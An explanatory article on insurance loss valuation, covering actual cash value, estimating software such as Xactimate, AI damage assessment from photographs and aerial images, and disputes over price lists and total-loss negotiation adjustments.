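# Oversight of AI damage and loss valuation in insurance claims

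## What an insurer owes after a loss, and where software sets the figure

Loss valuation is the part of an insurance claim where the insurer puts a sum of money on damage to a car, a building or its contents. An adjuster investigates the claim and settles the amount. Adjusters commonly use an estimating platform, such as CCC, Mitchell, Audatex or Xactimate, which builds an itemised estimate from stored parts prices, labour times and material costs. Some insurers add AI models that assess photographs of the damage, predict whether a car is worth repairing, or flag a claim as suspicious. Overseeing these tools means checking that the resulting sums match what the insurer owes, and making sure someone can find and correct the ones that do not.

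Under the principle of indemnity, insurance should return the policyholder to the financial position they held just before the loss, and no better. For fire insurance in California, the California Department of Insurance's *2026 Annual Notice* (2026) gives the measure of indemnity as the expense of replacing the lost thing "in its condition at the time of the injury". That expense is hard to calculate for something like a ten-year-old roof, which has no market price of its own.

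### Actual cash value and replacement cost

Depending on the policy, the insurer owes one of two amounts. Actual cash value is what the damaged property was worth just before the loss, usually measured as its market value or its replacement cost minus depreciation. Replacement cost is what it costs to repair or replace the property with new materials of like kind, with no deduction for age. A replacement cost policy pays more than strict indemnity would, since the owner of an old roof gets a new one.

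Suppose hail destroys a ten-year-old roof. A new one costs $20,000 and lasts 20 years. The simplest method of depreciation, which NJM's *Understanding Actual Cash Value and Replacement Cost* illustrates with a sofa, divides the replacement cost by the expected life and multiplies by the age:

$20,000 ÷ 20 years × 10 years = $10,000 of depreciation

The roof's replacement cost is $20,000 and its actual cash value is $10,000. If the policyholder bears the first $1,000 of any loss (the deductible), an actual cash value policy pays $9,000 and a replacement cost policy pays $19,000.

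Homeowners with replacement cost cover usually have to wait for the full sum, though. Most homeowners policies require the owner to finish the work first, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consumer Advisory*, and until then the insurer is likely to pay only the depreciated amount. In the example, the owner receives $9,000 first and the other $10,000 after the repair. California gives homeowners at least 12 months from the first payment to collect the rest, and at least 36 months after a declared state of emergency. An owner who cannot pay for the repairs upfront, or who decides not to rebuild, may never collect the rest, so the actual cash value figure matters even to people who bought replacement cost cover.

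Actual cash value is also the figure on which state laws differ most. *Defining Indemnity in the Context of Actual Cash Valuations* (2018), a paper from the law firm Carlton Fields, says actual cash value is meant to deliver indemnity but finds no single rule for calculating it. IRMI's *Depreciation of Labor in Calculating ACV* explains that many states allow a broad range of evidence, including market value, condition, location and use, while a few simply use replacement cost minus depreciation. California requires the deduction for physical depreciation to reflect the property's condition, and limits it to components that an owner would normally repair or replace during the building's life. A table of ages and expected lifespans is a starting point there, but it could give the wrong answer for a roof that has worn unusually well or badly.

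How the amount owed is defined can matter more than any error in measuring the damage. Justia's *California FAIR Plan Association v. Garnes* summarises a 2017 case in which an insurer argued that it could pay for a fire-damaged house either the repair cost minus depreciation or the house's fair market value of $75,000, whichever was lower. The appeal court sided with the homeowner, holding that California law sets the amount for a partial loss at the repair cost minus depreciation, up to the policy limit.

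Labour raises a similar question, because wages make up a large part of the cost of a roof and it is not obvious that labour wears out as shingles do. If half of the $20,000 in the example is labour and the insurer may depreciate only materials, the deduction for the same roof falls to $5,000 and the actual cash value rises to $15,000.

Jarret Sproull, an Illinois homeowner, sued State Farm for depreciating labour costs in his claim. The insurer had subtracted a $1,000 deductible and $394.36 for depreciation and taxes, and sent him a cheque for $317.18, according to the Chicago Business Litigation Lawyer Blog's *Illinois Supreme Court says State Farm, Other Insurers Can't cut Claims*. Midpage's *Sproull v. State Farm Fire* (2021) records that the adjuster used Xactimate and depreciated the labour in some lines of the estimate. Justia's *Sproull v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Co* sets out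 the legal question, which was whether an insurer may depreciate every component of replacement cost when its policy does not define actual cash value. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that, under such a policy, the insurer may not depreciate labour. Carlton Fields had already criticised rules of this kind, arguing that they produce sums with little resemblance to indemnification. The criticism has some merit, since the owner of a half-worn roof receives the full price of installing a new one. But when an insurer builds such a choice into the settings of its estimating software, it can apply a disputed reading of the law to thousands of estimates, even if the arithmetic in each is correct.

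### From first report to payment

When a driver hits a parked van, the driver is the policyholder and claims on their own insurance for damage to the car. The van's owner is a third-party claimant, who seeks payment from the driver's insurer without having a contract with it. The insurer assigns an adjuster and may also send an appraiser, who only estimates the damage. A software vendor supplies the estimating platform and often the AI models, usually under a contract with the insurer and not with either claimant. The repairer has to do the work for the amount offered. A state regulator, which in the United States has the main responsibility for supervising insurers, handles complaints and can inspect claim files.

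The claim begins when the driver reports the accident by phone or app. The insurer first decides how to handle the claim and who should do it, a step called triage. A model may make that assignment from the first few facts. A claim for a scraped door might go to straight-through processing, in which the insurer settles without a person reviewing the figure. An accident with injuries would normally go to an experienced adjuster.

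The next step is the damage estimate. An appraiser inspects the car, or the driver sends photographs from which an image model lists the parts to repair or replace, and the estimating platform prices the list. The insurer then compares the repair cost with the car's value. If repair is impossible or costs too much, the car is a total loss. A model can predict this from the first report, which saves the cost of towing a wreck to a body shop and then on to a salvage yard. For a total loss, the insurer has to value the car as it was before the accident. It commonly uses software that starts from the prices of comparable vehicles (similar cars advertised or sold nearby).

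A fraud model may score the claim at any of these stages. A high score can send the file to investigators and delay payment even if the estimate is right. A low score can speed up the claim, and *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) reports that some insurers use AI to pick out low-risk claims for faster handling. Payment is the last stage at which software may act, by approving the sum or sending the money. A car repair claim often continues after payment, because the shop may take off a bumper, find a bent support behind it and ask for a repair supplement, which is an addition to the first estimate.

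A house claim follows much the same stages. After a hailstorm an insurer may receive thousands of reports in a few days, so who waits depends largely on triage. An adjuster climbs onto the roof, or the insurer measures it from aerial images. The platform then builds the estimate line by line, from tearing off the old shingles to carting them away, and calculates depreciation for the lines to which the adjuster applies it. Total losses are rarer than for cars and depend on the cost of rebuilding and the policy limit. The insurer often pays in two parts, as in the roof example. It may then try to recover the money from whoever caused the damage, such as the maker of a faulty boiler, which is called subrogation. When regulators asked insurers how they used AI in home claims, subrogation was the most common use, with nearly 23% already using AI for it.

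These steps depend on one another. If a triage model sends a claim to straight-through processing, no adjuster looks at the photographs, and a mistake in the estimate will probably go undetected unless the claimant or the repairer notices it.

### Valuation, coverage and pricing

Valuation means deciding how much a covered loss is worth. It is easy to confuse with two other decisions insurers make, coverage and pricing. Coverage means deciding whether the policy insures the loss at all. For damaged shingles, for example, the insurer decides whether the policy includes hail and whether hail or old age ruined them. Pricing means deciding what premium to charge, which the insurer does before any loss occurs.

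The difference affects how much regulators see. Kevin Gaffney, then Vermont's insurance commissioner, said insurers reported less use of advanced AI in pricing and in choosing whom to insure because state insurance departments demand transparency there (Hilton, 2023, *NAIC*). In practice, valuation and coverage decisions also overlap. An adjuster who leaves a stained ceiling out of an estimate, believing the stain is older than the storm, has made a coverage decision, and the policyholder may see only a smaller total.

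Almost all US property policies contain an appraisal clause for disputes about the amount alone, and many car policies have a similar one. *Chapter 10 Appraisal* reproduces the standard fire policy's version. Either side can demand an appraisal in writing, and each then has 20 days to name a "competent and disinterested" appraiser. The two appraisers choose an umpire. If they cannot agree on one within 15 days, either side can ask a judge to choose. The appraisers then value the loss and refer their differences to the umpire. The award is the figure that any two of the three accept. California has required an appraisal provision in its standard fire policy since 1909, according to Midpage's *Gebers v. State Farm General*.

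Appraisal lets a policyholder challenge a figure without knowing how the software produced it, but it is a limited check on automated estimates. Appraisers can set the amount of a loss but cannot decide whether the policy covers it, as a court held in a dispute over a business's lost income (Insurance Journal, 2009). In California, neither side can compel an appraisal after a government-declared disaster, which is when claims are most numerous. A third-party claimant has no policy with the insurer and so no appraisal clause to invoke. Each side also normally pays its own appraiser and half of the umpire's fee. That expense would not make sense for a deduction of $394.36, so small errors repeated across many claims are unlikely to reach an appraisal panel.

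### How many insurers use AI in claims

The best figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators draft common rules and guidance, including a 2023 model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Regulators from nine states surveyed car insurers in 2021, and regulators from ten states later surveyed home insurers. The car survey left out companies with less than $75 million in annual car insurance premiums, and the home survey left out those with less than $50 million in annual home insurance premiums.

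The opening sentence of *NAIC survey* (Hilton, 2023) correctly reports that 88% of car insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it. The figure is widely repeated as the share that already use AI, including in the article's own headline. It covers every part of the business, so an insurer that was only testing a model for online advertising would count. The table separates these groups, using counts from Cole and colleagues and from Hilton, and the figure for current use among home insurers from the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2023).

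| | Car insurers (193 responded) | Home insurers (194 responded) |
|---|---|---|
| Use, plan or explore AI in any function | 169 (88%) | 136 (70%) |
| Use, plan or explore AI in claims | 155 (80%) | 117 (60%) |
| Use AI in claims now | 135 (70%) | 54% |

Even the bottom row overstates how often AI determines the settlement amount. Among the car insurers, 96 used AI in claims as an information source for adjusters, 58 to assign claims and 55 to evaluate images of the damage. Only 50, or about 26% of those surveyed, used it to determine settlement amounts. Nine used it to approve claims and none to deny them. Cole and colleagues found that the models for determining settlement amounts came mainly from outside vendors, while insurers tended to build their own for assigning and approving claims. Insurers may therefore know least about the models that determine how much they pay.

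But the surveys leave out a good deal of software. The NAIC's definition of AI covered systems that learn from data or reach results by steps that no programmer set out in advance. An estimating platform that multiplies labour hours by an hourly rate would not qualify, however much it influences the offer. The percentages are also shares of companies, not claims, so an insurer that tried a model on a few hundred claims counts the same as one that used it on every claim.

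The answers are also old. The car survey predates ChatGPT, and Cole and colleagues were still relying on it in 2026. Newer evidence is more limited. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, spoke to state regulators in August 2026, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Imsirovic described AI helping claims adjusters with summaries, and said that systems able to carry out a series of actions on their own were mostly in early pilots. When asked about governance, insurers most consistently answered that a human was in the loop, but Imsirovic had heard this mostly in conversation and had seen little documentation of it.

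## How damage estimates are made from photographs, aerial images and price lists

People use "AI estimate" to mean a list of what is damaged, a list of the repairs needed (the scope of work), or a price for those repairs. An image model may produce only the list of damage. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes a process for storm claims in which a vision model assesses the buildings and the insurer's separate cost and coverage calculations turn that assessment into payments. Mistakes can enter at any of these stages, and the person best placed to notice them may differ from one stage to another.

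### Finding the damage on a car

The person taking pictures for a photo estimate probably has no training in photography, so the software guides them through a set of shots. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models can document physical work, includes a typical sequence for a damaged car. The user photographs a whole side of the car from about two car lengths away, then each dent or scratch straight on from arm's length, with part of the next panel in the frame. They then take a close-up of the licence plate, followed by a picture of the car with a hand-held board showing the repair order number and the vehicle identification number (VIN). The wide shot helps show which panel a close-up belongs to, and the VIN identifies which parts fit the car.

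The software then has to recognise the parts and decide which are damaged, and research models often handle only one of these tasks. *Geo-vision* (2026), for example, starts from a picture already cropped to a single part and produces a score for whether that part is damaged. It does not outline the damage, judge its severity or price the repair. Detecting damage on a single part is still difficult, because a reflection or the edge of a panel can look much like a dent in an image.

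Segmentation outlines the damage by labelling each pixel as damaged or not. The standard public dataset, CarDD, has more than 4,000 photographs marked with six types of damage. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (Hogale, Pai and Ravi, 2026) cites an earlier model that scored 57 out of 100 on CarDD for matching hand-drawn outlines. The model scored only 34 on scratches and 17 on cracks, which are thin and cover few pixels.

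Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, offer another approach. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, further trained on labelled car photographs, classified damage about as well as conventional image models. Locating damage is harder than naming its type. Hogale and colleagues found that a small open model, Qwen-VL, named the type correctly 87% of the time, but it marked reflections as damage and missed long scratches entirely.

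They had a segmentation model find the damage and a language model write the report. They counted how many of 100 reports mentioned damage that human-checked outlines did not support. The share was 92% when the language model received only the claimant's description of the accident, and 78% when it received only the photograph. It fell to 31% when the model received the photograph, the outlines and a summary of the damage. A working system would probably do worse than 31%, because it would have to rely on the segmentation model's outlines, while those in the test came from people. However, the language model was fairly small, and larger ones may locate damage better. The 92% result is the most useful for an insurer, because it shows that a model can write a convincing list of damage from the claimant's description alone.

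It is hard to know how far these results apply to commercial products. *CrashSplat* (2025), which transfers damage found in photographs onto a 3D model of the car, notes that only a few public datasets mark where car damage is. Tractable, which sells damage-assessment AI to insurers, told Autobody News in 2024 that it had trained its AI on more than 500 million images.

### From a list of damage to a sum of money

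Once the software has a list of damaged parts, it predicts whether to repair or replace each one and how many hours the work will take. Jimmy Spears, Tractable's head of automotive, told Carrier Management in 2022 that the company's AI is calibrated to the way the insurer would write the repair. This makes commercial sense, but it makes the insurer's own practice the standard for a correct answer. If an insurer's appraisers have always repaired bumpers that other insurers would replace, a model that copies them will also recommend repair, and will look accurate when the insurer compares it with their past work.

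The estimating platform supplies most of the remaining figures. Mitchell (2022) says its platform uses the VIN to turn an AI model's recommendations into estimate lines for the particular vehicle. According to Autobody News, Mitchell gets its labour times by sending someone to a body shop to watch a technician fit a part. Painting the part has a separate labour time. Parts prices come from databases such as Mitchell's, and the insurer provides the hourly labour rates.

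CCC's product also predicts when a shop will need to blend paint into a neighbouring panel so that the colours match (Wood, 2026, *Supporting Appraisers with AI-Powered Estimating*). It applies each insurer's rules for sourcing parts, which could mean choosing a recycled door over a new one.

Suppose one car hits another's rear bumper at low speed, and the photographs show a cracked bumper cover and a broken tail lamp. The estimate below uses invented prices and leaves out tax.

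| Line | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New bumper cover | 1 part | $450 |
| Remove the old cover and fit the new one | 2 hours × $60 | $120 |
| New tail lamp | 1 part | $180 |
| Fit the lamp | 0.5 hours × $60 | $30 |
| Paint the cover | 3 hours × $60 | $180 |
| Paint materials | 3 paint hours × $40 | $120 |
| **Total** | | **$1,080** |

The insurer approves $1,080. The shop then takes off the bumper cover and finds a broken bracket that held a parking sensor, which no photograph of the outside could have shown. The shop asks for a repair supplement of $365: $85 for the bracket, $30 for half an hour's labour and $250 to recalibrate the sensor. The new total is $1,445, about a third more than the first estimate.

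When a repair shop finds damage that the estimate missed, the delay can matter as much as the money. Mark Garrett of the research firm J.D. Power said an insurer may take five or six days to get back to the shop, and may then have more questions (Jergler (2026), in *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?*). J.D. Power's surveys also found that some customers felt no one had used the photographs they sent.

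The missing bracket comes from a limit of the photographs, and a perfect image model would have missed it too. Errors by the software look different:

- **What is damaged.** If the image model overlooks the broken lamp, two lines disappear and the estimate falls by $210. Anyone who compares the estimate with the photographs can see the problem.
- **What work is needed.** If the model finds the crack but allows three hours to repair the old cover ($180) instead of buying a new one ($450), the estimate falls by $270. Every damaged part is still on the list, so it takes someone who knows bumper repair to object.
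- **What the work costs.** If the insurer pays $60 an hour where local shops charge $75, the 5.5 hours of labour come out $82.50 too low. The list of repairs is complete, and the same shortfall recurs on every claim in the area.

In the example, the pricing error is the smallest, but it may be the hardest for an outsider to prove. In a New York case, State Farm said it had paid a body shop the prevailing labour rate but never produced the survey behind that rate. *State Farm's missing rate survey revives body shop's $6,500 underpayment claim* (Santiago, 2026) reports that an appeals court revived the shop's claim for about $6,500.

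### When the insurer approves an estimate automatically

Many photo estimates still need a person to finish them. Mitchell told Autobody News that its software fills in about 70% of an estimate's lines on average. CCC said its software could complete 80% of the estimating process within two minutes, while the whole process normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. Photographs reduce travel even without AI. An appraiser can complete about 15 to 20 estimates a day from images but only three or four in the field, according to *AI and Its Impact on Automotive Claims* (Baudoux, 2021).

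Straight-through processing removes the appraiser's review as well. Wood explains that CCC's software can approve a complete estimate when the insurer's rules allow it. With Mitchell, the choice likewise depends on the insurer's business rules and the severity of the damage. An insurer might, for example, automatically approve estimates below $1,500 on cars that are still safe to drive. The $1,080 estimate would then be approved without the bracket.

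Another possible rule uses the model's confidence. Mark Fincher of CCC gave Autobody News the example of a body shop setting its app to accept an estimate when there is a 99% chance that a bumper needs replacing. That sounds strict, but an estimate contains many such predictions. Tractable's chief executive said that a typical one has 13 to 15 parts whose prices need checking. If the model has a 99% chance of being right about each of 14 parts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all of them is:

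0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.87

About one estimate in eight would then contain at least one wrong decision. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, since one dark photograph could spoil several predictions. The 99% figure also applies only to the question the model was answering. Fincher pointed out that a person might look at the same bumper and decide that the damage was there before the accident.

### Measuring and inspecting roofs from the air

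An insurer needs to know the size of a house's roof to price a new one. EagleView sells roof measurements taken from aerial images, which adjusters can import into Xactimate, and advertises them as 98.77% accurate against an independent benchmark (Claims Journal (2025)). That figure does not measure how reliably software finds damage. EagleView also offers damage detection from drone images, and Verisk's *Drone-based tools strengthen capacity to assess damage and gather estimates on repairs* (2025) announced that this product would connect to Xactimate too.

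*Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds roof damage in aerial images taken after the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri. One model outlines the roofs, and another labels each pixel inside the outlines as intact, partially damaged, severely damaged, covered by a tarp or hidden by shadow. The researchers used two models because a destroyed roof looks like the debris around it, and the single model they tried often missed the roofs with the worst damage.

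The system then calculates a damage ratio, counting tarps as damage and leaving out the shadowed pixels:

damage ratio = damaged pixels ÷ (damaged pixels + intact pixels)

Suppose a roof has 1,000 damaged pixels, 3,000 intact ones and 1,000 in the shadow of a tree. The ratio of damaged pixels to visible ones is 25%. But the shadow could hide anything from no damage to complete damage, so the damaged share of the whole roof is between 20% and 40%. An insurer that used only the ratio would miss that uncertainty.

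On average, the predicted ratio differed from the human labels by 6.66%, while the predicted damaged area differed by 27.69%. The ratio can stay close to the labels even when the areas are wrong, because an outline that is too small can shrink the damaged and intact areas together. Roofers charge by area, so the area error is more relevant to a claim.

The researchers designed the system to help plan disaster relief, and it would need much more work before an insurer could use it to price a single roof. Its results cover squares of land 252 metres across, which can contain many houses. Each pixel represents 35 centimetres, which is far too coarse to show hail marks on shingles. The calculation also leaves out slope, although a roof that rises 6 inches for every 12 inches of horizontal distance has about 12% more surface than its outline from above. Drone images could provide finer detail,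 but they would still miss hidden damage. Hidden damage also affects how researchers score these models. The people who labelled the Joplin images worked from the images alone, so if a roof looked sound from above but leaked, a model that called it intact would be scored as correct.

### AI-written scopes of work

Even when hail is known to have damaged 40% of a roof, the scope of work could be patching one slope or replacing the whole roof. It also has to include work that a picture of the damage doesn't show, such as tearing off the old shingles and taking them away.

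Software has drafted scopes from fixed rules for some time. Verisk's XactScope asked the estimator questions about the job and added the matching line items. Newer tools need less input. Verisk's XactGen Roofing generates line items and quantities from roof measurements, materials data and past industry data, and the user then edits the result (Verisk). Xactware, the Verisk business that makes Xactimate, still listed it as "coming soon" in mid-2026. Another Xactware tool lets a contractor describe a job in plain language and receive an estimate with quantities and quality levels. Xactware is also connecting its AI estimating to Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Xactware).

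DocuSketch, which makes cameras and software for documenting property damage, announced a similar product in March 2026. It produces a floor plan, scope and estimate while the technician is still at the property, according to R&R Magazine (2026). ForConstructionPros' *DocuSketch Launches 360AI to Turn Field Capture Into Floor Plans and Estimates* adds that the software turns spoken notes into scope items and links the documents to the evidence. That link is valuable for oversight because, if the scope includes a new ceiling, a reviewer can open the image of the room and check whether the ceiling is stained.

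Some researchers have built agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Hogale and colleagues built one for car damage that goes from a photograph to a claim letter and an action plan in seven steps. Ordinary code analyses the damaged area and looks up the policy, while a language model assesses coverage and writes the documents. The researchers had to instruct the model to list each piece of damage, check it against the policy and only then calculate the cost. Without that structure, it frequently skipped damage or invented cover for items the policy did not include. An agent like this decides coverage and valuation in one run, so a reviewer who sees only a low total may not know which of the two caused it.

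Contractors now also use these tools. Encircle sells software that turns a contractor's photographs, readings and notes into a scope and an Xactimate estimate (Encircle). Joe Ledbetter, a senior developer at the company, told Jergler that it produces roughly 1,000 AI scopes a day. Ledbetter argued that the use of AI on both sides is bringing contractors' and insurers' figures closer together. He also said that contractors' data is now "90% more accurate", but did not explain how the company measured this.

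Contractors and insurers could well be converging on the same estimates, since many disputes start with a sloppy scope of work. But their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when both work from the same photographs and price list, because they can then share the same mistakes. Their incentives also differ. Encircle tells contractors in its marketing that they miss billable items and are "leaving money on the table" (Encircle). Contractors therefore have more reason to use the software to find missing lines than to find unnecessary ones. Insurers have started using language models to read contractors' documents, and can run finished estimates through automated rules before a reviewer sees them (Xactware).

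Timothy Wieneke, who runs a property claims company, gave Jergler a less hopeful account. For a conference demonstration, he wrote prompts that made an AI tool halve or triple the estimate for one scope of work. A tidy, itemised estimate is therefore poor evidence that someone prepared it honestly, particularly if the other side cannot see the prompt. The demonstration does not show how often anyone does this on a real claim.

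### How Xactimate's price lists work

Pricing depends less on AI than any other part of a property estimate. An estimator or an AI tool chooses a line item, such as removing and replacing shingles, and the Xactimate software multiplies the quantity by a price from a local list. *Xactimate* (2024), by the US consumer group United Policyholders, reports that insurers and restoration contractors use products from Xactimate's maker on more than half of all property claims in the United States and Canada.

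Verisk publishes price lists for more than 460 local markets (Verisk). Each has about 13,000 items, according to Xactware's *Pricing Methodology Summary* (2024). The company gathers prices by surveying contractors and suppliers, taking data directly from suppliers and analysing completed estimates. It then groups similar prices and picks a point within the largest group. It aims to report the most common recent price, which is not necessarily the average.

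Diego (2026), in *Xactimate Pricing Manipulation*, a presentation for claims professionals, gives an example for roofing, which contractors price by the "square" of 100 square feet:

| Price per square | Number of submissions |
|---|---|
| $425 | 10 |
| $525 | 27 |
| $575 | 15 |
| $600 | 7 |

The largest group of submissions is at $525, so that becomes the list price. It is close to the average of about $530. But 22 of the 59 submissions are above the list price, and a homeowner who can find only those contractors will not get the roof replaced for that amount.

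Verisk publishes new price lists every month but does not research every price each time. It updates hourly labour rates monthly and changes material and equipment prices when its analysis indicates a change. After a disaster, it can publish lists as often as weekly.

The final sum also depends on settings that the estimator chooses. The "new construction" setting uses the same wages and material prices as the "restoration" setting but a higher assumed output per hour, which lowers the labour cost in many trades. Xactware describes the difference as slight.

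The depreciation settings can have a larger effect. Xactimate stores an expected life for each applicable item and lets the user mark the item as having had heavy or light use. Heavy use multiplies the item's age by 1.4, and light use multiplies it by 0.6. With normal use, the ten-year-old roof from the earlier example ($20,000 new, with a 20-year life) is worth $10,000. Heavy use raises its age in the calculation to 14 years and cuts its value to $6,000, while light use lowers its age to six years and raises its value to $14,000. The choice between heavy and light use therefore changes the valuation by $8,000, and it depends on someone's judgement of the roof's condition.

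### The dispute over the lists

Contractors have long complained that Xactimate's prices are below the market and that Verisk favours the insurers who are its major customers (R&R Magazine). United Policyholders, an advocacy group, finds that Xactimate estimates are lower than contractors' estimates in most situations. Consumer Watchdog's *How Technology Shapes Property Insurance* (2026) describes a homeowner, Bill May, whose rebuilding costs were about $1 million more than State Farm wanted to pay after using Xactimate. However, a campaigning group selected this case, and the gap could come from repairs left out of the estimate as well as from low prices.

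In *Xactimate is not the law*, Karnikian and Alexander (2026), lawyers who represent policyholders, argue that prices based on past jobs cannot keep up when a wildfire leaves thousands of people looking for a builder at once. They also say the software handles custom homes poorly, and that adjusters can lower an estimate by choosing the new construction setting or leaving out damage that takes judgement to find.

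Verisk's main reply is that a list price is a starting point that users can adjust, and that it does not guarantee a published price will suit a particular job. It also cites its research, which covers more than 5 million estimates a year, and its extra updates during disasters.

Those updates only partly answer the objection about wildfires. Suppose 20 contractors still quote $525 per square after a fire, 15 quote $700 and 15 quote $800. The most common price is still $525, even though 30 of the 50 now charge more. Verisk might group these quotes differently, but any method designed to find the most common price can lag when prices rise unevenly.

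Price lists can also become circular, because completed estimates feed into the research behind later lists (Verisk). If insurers refuse to pay more than the list price, contractors may write their estimates at that price to get paid, and those estimates then appear to confirm it. Surveys should reduce this problem if contractors report what they would charge without an insurer involved.

Verisk's licence is meant to prevent insurers from treating the price list as a ceiling. Users agree not to prohibit different prices where market conditions or the job justify them, according to the Restoration Industry Association (2025), which represents repair contractors. In April 2024, Verisk weakened some of the wording about adjusting prices, but it agreed within days to restore it after the association objected (Restoration Industry Association's *Xactware User License Agreement Language Restored*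 (2024)). Many adjusters and contractors had also wrongly assumed that Verisk updates every price each month, and the company later agreed to add disclaimers explaining that it does not. The association has since turned to the speed settings, opposing a new labour-efficiency category for large losses (Restoration Industry Association's *Advocacy in Action* (2026)). The licence is useful to contractors, but a homeowner who is not a party to it would probably struggle to enforce it.

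Some recent figures suggest that price matters more than scope in disputed claims. In 46 claims where both sides had itemised the work, the insurer's lower prices for the same repairs accounted for $7.2 million of the $8.5 million gap between the estimates, or about 85%. Repairs missing from the insurer's estimate made up the rest. The figures come from Claims Journal's *Lower Pricing Made Up 85% of the Estimate Gap* (2026), a promotional article for Finch Claims, which sells software to public adjusters, who represent policyholders in claims. The claims are not a representative sample, a few very large gaps make up much of the total, and the comparison cannot show which side's price was right.

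Either side can change the prices in its own estimate, so a price gap does not necessarily mean that the published list is wrong. Diego shows two estimates that cited the same Texas price list for April 2026 but contained figures of $975.33 and $705.25. Changing a price takes four clicks and a confirmation, and some printed reports mark a line as altered only if the user has changed its description. Karnikian and Alexander therefore advise policyholders' lawyers to demand the original Xactimate file, which records settings and changes that a PDF may leave out.

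## How a written-off car is valued, and the dispute over the negotiation adjustment

The policies in the lawsuits below require the insurer to pay the actual cash value of a totalled car, which the courts generally took to mean the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The car was not sold on the day of the crash, so the insurer has to estimate that price from comparable vehicles.

### From advertised prices to an offer

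In *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co.* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a regional US appeals court, described how State Farm valued a written-off car in Tennessee. An estimator inspected the damaged car, recorded its pre-accident condition and entered the details into Audatex's database. Audatex compared the car with the most similar of millions that dealers had advertised or recently sold. It adjusted those cars' prices and produced a report with a proposed value, which a claims handler checked and then discussed with the customer. Progressive uses a similar system that Mitchell designed with J.D. Power.

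A comparable vehicle may have fewer miles or a better sound system than the totalled car, so the software adjusts its price up or down for mileage and equipment. If the vehicle has only an advertised price, the software also subtracts a percentage, called the negotiation adjustment, on the assumption that the buyer will bargain. Bongat (2026), in *State Farm beats 90,000-member class action over total-loss car valuations*, explains that Audatex subtracted the negotiation adjustment first, then adjusted for mileage, equipment and options, averaged the results, and finally adjusted for the condition of the totalled car.

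Suppose the software finds three comparable vehicles with an average advertised price of $20,000, and the negotiation adjustment is 6%. The figures here are invented and leave out tax.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $20,000 |
| Negotiation adjustment (6%) | −$1,140 | −$1,200 | −$1,260 | −$1,200 |
| Mileage | +$300 | −$200 | −$700 | −$200 |
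| Equipment | $0 | +$200 | −$500 | −$100 |
| **Adjusted price** | **$18,160** | **$18,800** | **$18,540** | **$18,500** |

The totalled car had a torn seat and worn tyres, so the insurer takes off another $300 for condition and values it at $18,200. After a $500 deductible, the driver receives $17,700. The negotiation adjustment is the largest deduction in the example, and the only one that does not reflect a difference between the cars.

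In the Fourth Circuit case *Lynn Freeman v. Progressive Direct Insurance Company* (2025), the written-off car was a 2020 Chevrolet Equinox with 23,122 miles. Mitchell's software found three Equinoxes, all with lower mileage, advertised at $20,865, $21,490 and $23,887, an average of about $22,081. The adjustments reduced the average to $20,531.63, and Progressive offered that amount less the deductible.

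Details of the valuation vary by state. In Pennsylvania, Progressive averages Mitchell's figure with a second estimate based on the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) price guide, according to the Third Circuit's *Leon Drummond v. Progressive Specialty Insurance Co* (2025). The negotiation adjustments there lowered Mitchell's figure by 6.7% on average. Averaging the two estimates halves the effect of the adjustment, so a $1,200 deduction would cost the driver $600.

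The choice of comparable vehicles can affect a valuation as much as any percentage adjustment. The Seventh Circuit's *Heather Schroeder v. Progressive Paloverde Insurance Company* (2025) describes how Misty Tanner disputed Progressive's $7,062 valuation of a 2013 Chrysler 200. Progressive reran the system without the three comparable vehicles that had the lowest adjusted prices, a step few claimants would know to request, and raised its offer by $500. That increase offset most of the $549 by which the negotiation adjustments had lowered the original valuation.

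### What the adjustment assumes about buyers

Dealers may accept less than the price they advertise. State Farm's expert in *Clippinger* said using advertised prices alone would "artificially inflate" the value of totalled cars, and this is right in principle. If buyers pay 2.4% less than the advertised price on average, an insurer that ignored the discount would start its valuation $480 too high on a car advertised at $20,000.

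The policyholders' experts replied that buyers now compare prices online, which forces dealers to advertise a price close to the one they will accept. If so, the right adjustment might be close to zero.

This is a disagreement about data, and the result depends heavily on which sales the analyst counts. Suppose dealers advertise ten similar cars at $20,000 each. Six sell at that price and four sell for 6% less, at $18,800. The average discount is:

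(6 × 0% + 4 × 6%) ÷ 10 = 2.4%, or $480

If the analyst removes the six cars that sold at the advertised price, the average discount on the remaining four is 6%, or $1,200. No individual price is wrong, but the deduction is two and a half times as large. In the earlier example, the insurer would value the car at $18,920 with the 2.4% adjustment and at $18,200 with the 6% one. The 6% figure is the average discount among buyers who got one, but the insurer needs the average for all buyers, including those who pay the full price.

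The Seventh Circuit explains that J.D. Power takes sales records showing both the advertised and the final price, removes the ones it considers outliers, and then estimates final prices for each combination of make, model, year and market area. Until mid-2021, it treated every car that sold at or above its advertised price as an outlier. It then stopped excluding cars that sold at the advertised price, but the ruling describes no change for those that sold above it. As a result, the adjustments never predict that a car will sell above its advertised price. Before the 2021 change, they predicted that every car would sell below it.

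The 2021 change probably helped a great deal, but the remaining rule can still push the estimate down. Suppose one of the six full-price buyers had instead paid 6% extra. The average discount across all ten cars would be 1.8%, or $360. Removing only that car would raise the average to about 2.7%, or $533, while the old rule would still give 6%. J.D. Power's model is more complicated than a simple average, so these figures show the direction of the problem but not its size.

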